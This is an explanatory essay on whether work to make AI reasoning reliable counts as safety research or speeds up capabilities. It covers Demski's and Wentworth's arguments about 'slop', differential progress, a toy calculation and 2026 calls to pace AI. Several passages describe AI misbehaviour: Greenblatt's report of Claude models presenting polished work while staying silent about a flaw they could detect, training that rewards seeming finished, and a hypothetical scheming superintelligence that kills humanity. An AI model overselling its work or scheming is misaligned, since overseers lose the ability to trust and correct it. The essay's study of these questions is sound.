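# Is research on making AI reasoning reliable safety work or capabilities acceleration?

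## What is reasoning reliability, and what does it mean to call work on it safety work?

Reasoning reliability is how dependably an AI system's reasoning is valid, consistent and free of uncorrected error. Researchers in this area want language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to detect their own mistakes, give consistent answers and reason correctly even when a question is misleading. Some of these researchers call the work AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Others in that field call it capabilities work, which is research that mainly expands or improves what AI systems can do, and they think it speeds the development of dangerous systems.

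Suppose someone asks a model to prove that no fraction squared equals 2. The model returns a page of tidy algebra, but one line halfway down begins "since the square root of 2 is irrational", which restates the claim, so the proof assumes what it was supposed to prove. A researcher then collects a few thousand proofs with similar faults, asks mathematicians to mark the bad steps, and trains the model until it flags such steps by itself. The question is whether she has made AI safer or more capable.

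Models do sometimes assume the conclusion they are meant to prove. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI safety, complained in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) that when he brought models his own technical problems, they gave him arguments that looked plausible but, on close reading, assumed the conclusion in one of the steps. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the holes in those from OpenAI's o1. Evaluators who read olympiad proofs by o1, DeepSeek R1 and other models of that time for *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) listed begging the question among the fallacies they found. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) defines circular reasoning to include using the conclusion as a hidden premise.

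Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, describe a related fault they call premise smuggling. In their example, the problem was whether two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero. The correct answer is that they are not equivalent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash began one attempt by declaring the first measure equivalent to a simpler one, called this "a fundamental result", and reasoned correctly from there to the wrong answer. The declared result is false, and the answer to the problem depends on it. A manual audit found at least one unsupported premise of this kind in each of the eight proofs in the sample, but eight proofs from one mid-tier model are weak evidence of how common the fault is elsewhere.

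Stronger models still miss such faults when they check proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 888 model-written proofs that experts had already marked. The paper's category of reasoning errors includes circular arguments. When only the verdict of valid or invalid was counted, GPT-5.5 rejected 73 percent of the invalid proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 38 percent.

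### Consistency, correction and robustness

Reasoning reliability covers three skills.

- **Logical consistency** is agreement among a system's separate answers under the rules of logic and probability. A model that gives rain tomorrow a 70 percent chance and a dry day a 50 percent chance lacks it.
- **Error correction** is finding and repairing mistakes in reasoning, one's own or another system's. A model that rereads its proof, spots the circular step and replaces it has done this.
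- **Reasoning robustness** is reaching the same sound conclusion despite rewording, irrelevant detail, biasing hints or hostile input. A model has it if its answer to a sum stays the same after the user adds, "I'm fairly sure it's 12."

The circular proof shows how much these can differ, because only error correction catches its fault. A search for contradictions will find nothing wrong with the page, since any claim follows from itself, and the model might produce the same page however the user words the request.

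### How models learn to reason

Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before answering a hard question. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one, so nobody has to read the steps. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, credit this method with raising models' results on two well-known mathematics competitions from poor to near-perfect within a year.

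They also describe the limits of rewarding a model for its final answer. A model can reach the right number through bad logic and still be rewarded, and a proof usually has no final number to check. Models trained this way are also poor judges of proofs and often accept ones with obvious flaws.

Their remedy, developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek, is close to what the researcher in the opening case does. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with small gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The team then trained a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a proof and scores it, and rewarded it for coming close to the mathematicians' score. But a verifier could earn that reward by guessing the right score and inventing the flaws. So the team trained another model to check whether the reported flaws exist, and made its judgement part of the verifier's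 reward.

The last step was to train a model that writes proofs and then criticises them. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-criticism),

where the second term depends on how close the model's own score comes to the verifier's and on whether the flaws it reports are real. Take a proof that deserves 0. If the model claims full marks for it, it earns nothing. If it gives itself 0 and names the real flaw, it can earn 0.24. A correct proof, correctly recognised as such, earns the full 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

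The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90, using a great deal of computing time per problem. Shao and colleagues say the method may help develop "more capable mathematical AI systems". Someone worried about flawed proofs in AI safety research could have run much the same project and described it as safety work.

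### Differential progress

People on both sides of the dispute often judge whether such a project helps by differential progress, which means advancing what reduces risk faster than what creates it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea early on in *Existential Risks* (2002), calling it "differential technological development". He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but argued that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. They should therefore try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up useful ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines and sensors ahead of biological weapons.

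In that text, Bostrom called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective, unless responsible countries made them. He also put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth hastening, so the idea did not begin as an argument for slowing AI down. He reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that it could help against other threats.

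Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to research in 2012, according to *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project*. They wanted progress on AI safety to outpace progress on AI capability, so that safe superhuman AI arrives before any other kind. The entry *Differential intellectual progress* on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, adds that a safe system needs both raw capability and a theory of how to make it safe, while an unsafe one needs only the capability. If that is right, work that brings all advanced AI closer raises risk unless safety theory keeps up.

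A more recent version of the principle drops the focus on AI. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes it as using the risk-reducing interactions between technologies "by affecting their relative timing". He means safety technologies that make a risky one less harmful (such as carbon capture at a power plant), defences, and substitutes that arrive early or replace the risky technology. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, list AI as one application. They add that the approach works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and they think both are sometimes possible.

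In most of these examples, the protection is separate from the danger. A government can fund a vaccine without funding the pathogen. The skill of spotting a circular step is dual-use, meaning it serves both to reduce risk and to increase it. It is harder to fund on its own because the same model can use it to write better proofs, as DeepSeek's does.

### Three tests of what counts as safety

People who say that research "counts as safety" may be talking about the researcher's motive, the model property that improves, or the effect on total risk. The opening case can count as safety work in one of these senses but not in another.

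**Motive.** *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that nearly everywhere in the field, people understand safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By this test, a researcher's project is safety work if she began it because she feared that flawed proofs would slip into safety work, but the same project is not if a team did it to win mathematics competitions. The test is easy to apply as long as people are candid about their reasons, but it classifies the two projects differently even though the trained model would be the same.

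*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains, sets a stricter standard. It counts technical improvements as safety work if they raise a system's safety properties disproportionately compared with its other attributes. To meet this standard, the researcher would have to show that her model improved more at noticing bad proofs than at mathematics in general.

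The evidence is mixed on whether noticing flaws in proofs is separate from general mathematical ability. Kong and colleagues compared how well eleven models write proofs with how well they judge them, using a matched set of 31 doctoral-level problems. The rank correlation (1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated) between writing proofs and rejecting invalid ones was 0.784, so on that measure noticing flaws looks much like general mathematical ability. The correlation between writing proofs and judging them well overall was only 0.214, partly because some strong provers are too strict. On the full set of proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid ones, nearly all over minor issues such as notation or a conventional omission.

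Training can also improve a model's ability to notice errors more than its other reasoning skills. Kong and colleagues built a verifier from a small model that had scored 27.0 on undergraduate proof-writing, against 64.5 for GPT-5.5. After training, it rejected 85 percent of the invalid proofs in a held-out set, up from 52 percent, and judged proofs better overall than GPT-5.5 did. Part of that gain came from running the verifier eight times and accepting a proof only if every run passed it, and the test proofs, though new to the verifier, came from the same benchmark. Still, a mediocre prover became a good checker. A researcher who stopped there could fairly claim under the property test to have done safety work, but the claim would be much weaker if they then used the checker to train a better prover, as DeepSeek did.

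The last test, **effect**, compares total risk with the work to total risk without it, so its result depends on what other people would have done. DeepSeek described its method in November 2025. If the researcher had started an identical project the following month, she would probably have changed little, for better or worse. If she had published it two years earlier, with the same motive and the same model, AI companies everywhere could have had stronger systems sooner, along with whatever protection against flawed proofs the method brings.

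So her project can be safety work by motive and capabilities work by the property it improves, while we don't yet know its effect. If flawed AI-written arguments about safety turn out to be a serious danger, a team that only wanted a better Putnam score may also have reduced risk.

Most of the dispute is about the research's effects. Demski himself expects this kind of research to be dual-use and to speed up capabilities, and the readers who objected in the comments on his post did not question his motives.

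People who call this safety work argue that AI systems will do a growing share of the research that later systems' safety depends on. If they produce slop, meaning output that looks convincing but is wrong in ways that are hard to spot, people will rely on false assurances. They think better reasoning would reduce this danger even if it made AI progress faster overall.

Those who call it capabilities work answer that the main thing today's AI lacks to be dangerous is the ability to form correct understandings of complex subjects. They argue that research supplying this ability speeds up the danger about as much as the help AI could give, and leaves everyone less time to prepare.

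## Why might unreliable AI reasoning lead to catastrophe?

Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, which means getting it to pursue the aims its developers intend. Some researchers hope that AI systems of roughly human ability will help to work this out. John Wentworth, who does research on AI alignment, explained in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) how relying on such help could end in disaster even if the AI never tried to deceive anyone. His argument has four premises:

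1. An AI company builds a system that can greatly speed up research, and its safety team asks the system how to align superintelligence.
2. The system produces slop, a proposal that looks right and is wrong.
3. Nobody can test the proposal safely, because a real test would mean building a superintelligence and risking everyone's life. The team is also badly placed to judge it by argument, since all its work so far has been on much weaker AI.
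4. The company believes it has the solution, so it applies the proposal and lets the AI improve itself further.

If all four hold, people discover the mistake too late or never. Wentworth assumes that a superintelligence will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone solves the technical problems first. He thinks these four steps are the typical way for things to go wrong if the big AI companies carry on as they do now, but he doesn't estimate the probability of any of them.

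Wentworth argues that some obvious precautions might not help. If the team asked the system to find holes in its own proposal, or to prove that the proposal will work, they would probably get arguments that merely sound good to these particular researchers, because such arguments are much easier to find than a real solution. The team could also check the system for signs of scheming and correctly find none, and the proposal would still be wrong.

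Better AI reasoning would address the second premise, but it would help little in some other versions of the story that Wentworth gives a lot of weight. In one, the company never asks its safety team. In another, its leaders want the team only for safetywashing. A large organisation might also garble a good solution while implementing it.

### A shared interest

Wentworth used the argument to criticise research on containing AI systems that scheme. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski concluded from it that if slop is the more likely route to disaster, safety researchers and capabilities researchers both want models that reason well. Safety researchers have long worried about publishing anything that could speed up AI, but he suggested that work against slop might deserve an exception.

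AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and Demski expects them to do this more. He expects people to stay partly involved, but at some point they or the AI may make a mistake that pushes development badly off course. He compares humanity to a large group crossing unfamiliar country. Nobody can leave the group and everyone will probably share its fate, so before telling the others something, a member should ask whether saying it would make a wrong turn more or less likely. Demski called all this "conjectural".

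Demski wants models to be "coherent" in a broad sense, which he illustrates with four properties. One is that a model's values should apply in every context. Current models reason fairly well about morality when it is the subject, but he wants the same concepts to influence them when they write software. He takes the ease of jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) as a sign that models often don't apply these concepts. This property goes beyond reliable reasoning, since a model could reason faultlessly from bad values.

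A model's beliefs should also carry across contexts. A model that can explain what a circular argument is, and then writes one, has failed to apply that knowledge to its own writing.

Demski also wants models to prefer reasons to rationalizations, which means drawing conclusions from arguments instead of choosing an answer and then looking for a justification. Such a model would stop short of the conclusion if it couldn't find a valid proof. He had expected language models to do this because mathematicians write most proofs for a fairly broad audience, so a model that discusses an area fluently should also have learnt to write valid steps in it. Its failed proofs should then consist mostly of valid steps that don't reach the conclusion. Instead, the models he used reached the conclusion through a clever but flawed argument, and he wasn't sure why.

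The remaining property is metacognition, or knowing the limits of one's knowledge. A language model assigns probabilities to what text comes next. Demski argues that it therefore has no natural way to distinguish uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the wording, and that this leads it to make things up confidently.

One reader replied that these were just basic skills of any good researcher. The reader guessed that AI developers would beat human scores within a year or two if somebody built tests for these skills and enough money was at stake.

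### The two worlds

Another reader asked for a concrete example, and Demski answered with two imagined futures. In both, someone invents a technique for language models that Demski calls "belief propagation". With this technique, a model that has knowledge in one context will use that knowledge in almost every other context where it applies.

In World A, the inventors keep the technique secret to avoid speeding up AI. Two years later, a model called GPT-7 proposes safety measures that are superhumanly convincing but inadequate. They become the dominant approach, and anyone who tries to publish the technique by then gets little attention. After a few more rounds of development, the companies have a superintelligence, which schemes and soon kills all humans. Scheming causes the deaths in this story, but the companies kept going because slop had led them to think it was safe.

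In World B, the inventors publish their technique, and developers adopt it in place of current training methods, which centre on reinforcement learning. Two years later, GPT-7 assesses its own safety proposals realistically, and good arguments prevail over bad ones much more often. AI progress is faster overall, but Demski considers it significantly safer.

Demski admits that the technique is unrealistically good. Secrecy also has very little chance to help in his story, because GPT-7 arrives after two years in both worlds. The reader who had asked for the example hoped that without such a technique GPT-7 would not be much good at speeding up AI research, which would leave people more time. The reader suggested that the inventors could show the idea to a few trusted colleagues and go to the companies later with a small model that demonstrated a more than tenfold gain in efficiency. Demski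 thought that waiting was "doomed", because training runs will get more expensive and outsiders will find it harder to achieve anything significant.

### Is slop anything more than weakness?

One commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* objected that "AI that produces slop" is almost a synonym for "AI that doesn't work very well". The commenter reasoned that if AI systems have wiped out humanity, their output can't have been all that bad. And if a system's ideas about safety only sound good, its ideas for improving itself should only sound good too, so Wentworth's company would have no self-improvement to turn up. On this view, asking for less slop means asking for stronger AI, and Demski's proposal amounts to building extraordinarily powerful AI right away in the hope that it will solve alignment.

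Demski argues that a system can produce many bad ideas and still improve itself, because developers can quickly test the short-term effects of a change and discard the ideas that fail. The dangerous ideas are those that work at first and cause trouble later. A system can also train on the short-term results, which should make it less sloppy about them than about long-term effects. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems are especially good at AI research and development, partly because companies try hard to make them so and partly because the work is "pretty verifiable". If he is right, a system could be good at building its successor but bad at judging whether the successor will be safe.

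Demski also distinguishes slop from weakness. He worries that models are becoming convincing faster than they are becoming truthful. He describes a developer who tried an AI tool meant to build whole applications from a short description. The first simple examples seemed like magic, but the developer's excitement faded over the next few hours, and he decided that the tool's makers had optimised it for the sort of example people try first. Demski expects later systems to impress people for days or weeks, and eventually for months or years, before anyone finds the fault.

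A model can become stronger and more misleading at once, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a weak model answers 100 hard questions and gets 20 right. Reviewers accept all the right answers and catch 70 of the 80 wrong ones, so a third of the 30 answers they accept are wrong. A stronger model gets 40 right, but its mistakes are so persuasive that the reviewers catch only 20 of the 60, so half of the 80 answers they accept are wrong. If the stronger model had replied "I don't know" to 50 of the questions it got wrong, the reviewers would have accepted at most 10 wrong answers along with the 40 right ones.

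Greenblatt has reported some evidence that real models are like this. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he writes that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. He once had AI systems write a set of questions that take several steps to answer. In the first version, the questions revealed one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem, but when he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw.

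That example is evidence against the idea that slop comes only from limited ability, because the model was able to find the flaw. But Greenblatt is unsure how much of such behaviour comes from what training has pushed models to do and how much from limited ability. His account rests mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often gave them very hard tasks with little supervision, which he thinks makes the behaviour more common. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding system, oversells its work less.

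His explanation also complicates Demski's proposal. Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how companies grade hard-to-check work during training, which can reward a model for seeming to have finished. If so, better reasoning alone might not fix the problem, since a model could use it to make its work look good. Developers would also have to grade the work better.

### If the warning changes nothing, or the model schemes

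The commenter also expects people to build superintelligence even if alignment is unsolved. They argued that it therefore hardly matters whether earlier systems fail to solve alignment by producing slop or by replying "I don't know", since nobody has a solution in time either way. Demski called this a significant point. Another reader added that people who want a reason to race ahead can already find plenty without AI's help.

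Demski replied that his position depends to some extent on "I don't know" being a much better output than convincing slop. An admission of ignorance gives a company a reason to stop, but only if the company listens. He agreed that if the leading companies don't care about their own AI's assessment of whether it is safe to proceed, sharing with them almost any insight that could improve capabilities is a bad idea. This concern challenges Wentworth's fourth premise. In Wentworth's story, the company goes ahead because it believes it has a solution. A company that would go ahead regardless gains nothing from a more candid AI.

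Demski's argument also depends on scheming not being the main danger in the near term. He says work against slop must not make scheming much more likely, and that it would do harm in some of the futures where slop isn't what kills people. A scheming model that reasoned better would presumably also hide its aims better. Greenblatt doubts the two dangers are fully separate, because he thinks training that rewards models for looking good could also produce schemers.

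### What has changed since early 2025

Demski's complaint about proofs is the most dated part of his case. In February 2025 he found the models' output "worse than useless" for his own technical problems, saying they were strikingly good at discussing well-established mathematics but failed when he asked for something a little creative. Nine months later, DeepSeek described a self-checking system whose near-perfect Putnam score is hard to reconcile with that assessment. Kong and colleagues found that strong models still accept some invalid proofs. That is a good reason to check a model's proofs, but it no longer supports the view that models are useless for creative mathematics.

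Mathematical proofs can also be checked in a way that doesn't depend on how persuasive they are. A colleague had predicted to Demski that OpenAI's o3-pro would write proofs with flaws so subtle that he would need a team of mathematicians to find them. Demski disagreed, saying he could ask the model for a machine-checkable version, in which every step is in a formal language and a program confirms that each one follows. If the model couldn't supply one, he could count the proof as a failure.

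This progress should directly help some safety research. Demski has worked on when one agent can justifiably trust another, and he thought that AI could be useful there if it invented fewer fake proofs. But the progress also supports the objection the commenter made to his proposal, that safety researchers might as well do other useful work until capabilities researchers solved the problem. Researchers at DeepSeek have roughly done that for mathematics.

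Much of alignment, though, is conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions that can be settled only by argument, not by a practical test. A program can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true of a real AI system or whether the theorem captures what people mean by "safe". Demski wrote that the field still lacked a good formal model of what solving the hardest parts of AI safety would mean, so for those parts there isn't yet a theorem to prove.

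People disagree about how serious the problem already is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, and that help from other models is useful mainly because the records get long. Greenblatt's examples partly support this, since he found the flaws by looking at the work or asking about it. But Wentworth's third premise is about plans for aligning superintelligence, and it is harder to see that such a plan won't work than to see that a model has skipped part of a task.

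In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour he describes would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own, and about a 45 percent chance that it would be virtually eliminated. But he thought something similar was very likely to persist on the work that is hardest to check, where experts often disagree and checking an answer may not be much easier than producing it. He says current models often seem barely to try on conceptual and writing tasks. Greenblatt's impressions are weaker evidence than a controlled test, but they suggest that Wentworth's second premise still holds for the kind of question Wentworth's imaginary safety team would ask.

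## When does speeding up a dual-use skill reduce risk?

Even if slop is a serious danger, anyone building AI could use a fix for it. One reader of Demski's post asked what would stop people from using less sloppy models to speed up capabilities research just as much as safety research. If they did, the gap between the two would stay the same or widen, and the world would have less time to react.

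Another reader defended Demski by setting out what they took to be the reasoning. Today's AI can't speed up safety research by much. By default, AI will become able to do so at about the same time as it becomes dangerous, which leaves little time to use its help. So it makes sense to develop the helpful skills sooner, even if the dangerous ones also arrive sooner. The reader had in mind helpful skills arriving three days earlier and dangerous ones arriving one day earlier.

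A critic in the same thread thought every day gained for safety would also bring the danger a day closer. The critic argued that the main thing AI still needs to become a dangerous superintelligence is the ability to form correct understandings of complex subjects, which is basically what removing slop means. The critic added that if safety researchers only wanted better tools, they could all pause work for six months, but that this obviously wouldn't help.

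The critic accepted that some projects have a much better ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. One example was JargonBot, a tool that explains technical terms on the forum LessWrong. It helps safety researchers slightly and almost certainly doesn't bring dangerous AI closer. The critic complained that Demski had assumed, without argument, that work against slop has a similarly good ratio.

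### How good the rate has to be

A small calculation shows what depends on the rate. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and nobody in the thread proposed it. Suppose AI becomes useful for safety research in month S and dangerous in month D. People do h units of safety work a month before S, and a units a month after it, with AI's help. By the time AI is dangerous, they have done

hS + a(D − S)

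units in total. Now suppose that reliability research brings S forward by s months and D forward by d months. The period without AI's help becomes s months shorter, and the period with it becomes s − d months longer. Total safety work therefore rises only if

(s − d)a > sh.

Let S be 24, D be 30 and h be 1. If AI doubles the pace of safety work from S onward, people do 24 + 2 × 6 = 36 units by D without the research. Research at the defender's rate, counted in months instead of days, moves S to 21 and D to 29, which raises the total to 21 + 2 × 8 = 37 units.

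| Case | s | d | a | Total without the research | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three for one, AI doubles the pace | 3 | 1 | 2 | 36 | 37 |
| Three for one, AI adds a fifth to the pace | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 31.2 | 30.6 |
| One for one, AI doubles the pace | 1 | 1 | 2 | 36 | 35 |

So even three for one is good enough only if AI makes safety work more than one and a half times as fast. At two for one, AI would have to more than double the pace of safety work, while at ten for one it would have to increase the pace by more than a ninth.

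If the research makes helpful AI and dangerous AI both arrive one month sooner, it increases risk, however much the helpful AI speeds up people's work. They still have six months to work with the helpful AI, but one month less to work before it arrives.

### If companies would do the work anyway

Companies have commercial reasons to make AI more reliable, since customers don't want to pay for mistakes. One person who replied to Demski was building a startup around reducing slop and had almost put Wentworth's post in a pitch to investors. Another reader noted that more and more brilliant people work on capabilities, and thought it a "forlorn hope" that they wouldn't have the same ideas. Demski assumes the leading companies will race ahead anyway, and he would rather they did so with less slop.

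If a company would have made the same discovery a little later, the research moves both dates by less. Suppose a project would bring S forward by three months and D by one if nobody else were working on the problem. With a company close behind, it might move them by only 0.3 and 0.1 months. If AI doubles the pace of safety work, the project's gain shrinks from 1 unit to 0.1. If AI speeds it up by only a fifth, the project's loss shrinks from 0.6 units to 0.06. Having a company close behind therefore makes the effect smaller but doesn't turn a loss into a gain.

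"Someone else would do it anyway" is a weak defence of this research. If it is true, one researcher's contribution makes less difference, whether the research is helpful or harmful. She also uses time she could have spent on safety work that no company would pay for.

Whether a project raises or lowers risk can depend on which parts of the work companies would have done anyway. They already train their models hard on mathematics and programming but, as Greenblatt's experience suggests, have had less success with conceptual reasoning. If a project improves both mathematics and conceptual reasoning, the gains in mathematics might have come soon without it, so its contribution would be to conceptual reasoning. That could make the rate better than it first appears, but only if dangerous AI needs good conceptual reasoning less than safety research does.

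### Is anything else holding dangerous AI back?

The critic also argued that it hardly matters when AI learns to reason well. Superintelligence will require this skill, so its harms and benefits will come sooner or later. The critic expected the time between AI that reasons well and superintelligence to be about the same whether the skill arrives tomorrow or in 20 years. If so, getting the skill early doesn't give anyone longer to use it before superintelligence arrives.

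The critic said that to think otherwise, one would have to believe in a "second bottleneck", some other obstacle to superintelligence that exists today, will have shrunk in 20 years, and has nothing to do with reasoning. In the calculation, such an obstacle would hold D in place while S moved. If D didn't move at all, the three-for-one project would raise the total from 36 to 39 when AI doubles the pace, and from 31.2 to 31.8 when AI adds only a fifth to it.

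Computing power is the obvious candidate. The critic thought the world already had far more of it than superintelligence would need, but admitted that many people disagree. Those people, the critic added, would probably say that more computing power is the only way to make AI reason better, so good reasoning couldn't arrive early without it. That claim seems too strong, because someone can believe that scale matters a great deal and still think other methods help. The small verifier that Kong and colleagues trained is a modest example.

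An Anthropic forecast fits the second-bottleneck view. According to Tom's Hardware, the company argues that if models can fully improve themselves, the available computing power will almost entirely determine the pace of progress. Developers who got reliable reasoning early, while they had fewer chips, might then have to wait longer for superintelligence. But the forecast is about one possible future, and progress limited by chips could still be very fast.

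The defender mostly agreed with the critic about the main obstacle, but thought that an AI might understand one complex subject without understanding all of them. Such an AI might know enough to speed up safety research but lack the broad understanding that would make it dangerous. For instance, it could suggest new mathematical concepts for a human researcher to sift through. But the defender doubted that a lack of mathematics was the main thing holding safety research back.

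Another commenter thought that some aspects of intelligence, closer to wisdom than to cleverness, matter more for solving alignment than for building superintelligence. An AI with them might tell its developers that it couldn't solve alignment and that they should stop scaling up. But the commenter considered these aspects too central to capabilities to publish work on them. So someone can believe that the rate is better than one for one and still doubt that it is good enough.

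### Demski's objection to a single scale

Demski thinks it is too simple to put safety and capabilities on one scale and try to get safety further ahead. He thinks human extinction, if it happens, would come after many mistakes of different kinds and sizes, not at the end of a single race. An AI that produces less slop, he argues, helps everybody make fewer of these mistakes.

Demski compares humanity to a reckless teenager who runs around constantly and will eventually run off a cliff. Someone could give the teenager magic sneakers that increase speed but also improve reaction time, eyesight and wisdom. The teenager might reach the edge sooner, or might stop just short of it. Demski calls this "a tough call". He would hand over the sneakers if he cared more about the chance of reaching adulthood than about the expected number of teenage years. He would withhold them if he thought the teenager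 had no chance of surviving either way.

Demski also uses cliffs to explain why better reasoning could make fast progress less dangerous. He pictures everything people might want AI to do as a landscape, with easy tasks in the centre and hard ones further out. AI that generalises badly does very well up to a cliff edge, then fails suddenly. People who see it excel at the easy tasks assume it will do just as well past the edge, and the AI may make the same mistake about itself. If its ability declined gradually instead, people would have more warning. Demski concedes that AI with this more gradual decline would probably also spread to new tasks much faster.

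His objection exposes a weakness in the calculation, which treats every unit of safety work as equally good. If some AI-assisted work is slop, better reasoning would raise *a* as well as move the dates. In the one-for-one case, the total falls from 36 to 35, but if the research also raised *a* from 2 to 2.5, the total would be 23 + 2.5 × 6 = 38. The total returns to 36 if *a* reaches about 2.17, an increase of roughly 8 percent. So Demski can be right about the overall effect even if the critic is right about the dates.

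But the sneaker story doesn't show that real research has this effect. Demski chose shoes that improve both judgement and speed, and the dispute is about how much the research would improve each. The reader who had asked about the gap thought time was too precious to give up if the main benefit was to take away one more false reason for confidence. Someone else, who was already working on the problem, asked how to be sure that sharing the results with a leading AI company would speed up alignment more than capabilities. Demski answered that he wasn't sure he could make his case well in terms of differential progress. He thought that if people expect to die of slop, they should work against it.

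The calculation also assumes that more safety work always means less risk. If aligning superintelligence took 100 units of work, doing 37 instead of 36 would barely reduce the risk.

### What a month is worth in 2026

Most of this exchange took place in early 2025. Since then, people who run AI companies have started to say that extra time is now much more valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have done much with the time. He says the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so studying them to learn about the risks of later AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if developers used it well, even an extra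 year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In the terms of the calculation, Amodei thinks that a month of safety work now produces far more than it did in 2023, so bringing D forward by a month loses more. If AI has already become useful for safety research, then S is in the past and nobody can bring it forward. Suppose six months remain until D and a is 2. Research that brings D forward by a month then loses 2 units of safety work, and it would have to raise a to 2.4 to make up for that.

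Whether S has passed depends on the kind of safety work. Amodei mainly discusses models as objects of study. Wentworth's safety team needs an AI that can help solve superintelligence alignment, and according to Greenblatt, current models are still poor at that kind of thinking. The defender's argument therefore still applies to conceptual work but is weaker for research that people can already do well with today's models.

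People outside the laboratory can also use the time before D to prepare. In July 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The calculation doesn't include this preparation. If it were worth more than 1 unit per month, the three-for-one project would do harm even when AI doubles the pace of safety work.

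That same month, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this research, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google, who signed the statement, thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

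Delaying D could easily matter more than the research. If every leading developer waited six weeks and D moved back by the same amount, people would gain nearly 3 units if a is 2, compared with 1 unit from the three-for-one project. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and that it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So developers can use extra time for ordinary engineering as well as new alignment ideas.

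But one company's delay may hardly change D. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as WSOC-TV reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also admits that when Anthropic is ahead, it "accelerates the field". Elon Musk endorsed the call for pacing but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would do little about the danger in Wentworth's story, which comes from a company's internal use of AI. President Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown, as WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).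 Anyone deciding whether to speed up a dual-use skill shouldn't count on a slowdown to make up for the speedup.

### When AI does the research

AI's growing role in AI research could make d larger. A model that reasons better can help build a better successor, so one improvement in reasoning may keep bringing D forward long after its discovery. The nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WSOC-TV.

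Faster progress also shortens the time that people have with a helpful AI. If AI's own work halved the six months between S and D, the total in the calculation would fall from 36 to 30 units. If reliability research caused even a fifth of that drop, it would reduce the total by 1.2 units, which is more than the three-for-one project gains.

METR's estimate doesn't show how much of the speed-up depends on reliable reasoning. Demski points out that developers can quickly test an AI's ideas for improving a model, which suggests that some of the speed-up doesn't depend on it. Safety researchers have no such test for a plan to align superintelligence, so they may need reliable reasoning more than capabilities researchers do. This is probably the best reason to think that the rate is better than one for one, at least for work on questions that are hard to check. The critic could answer that an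 AI also needs good judgement to choose which experiments to run, and that this judgement matters more as AI takes over more of the research.

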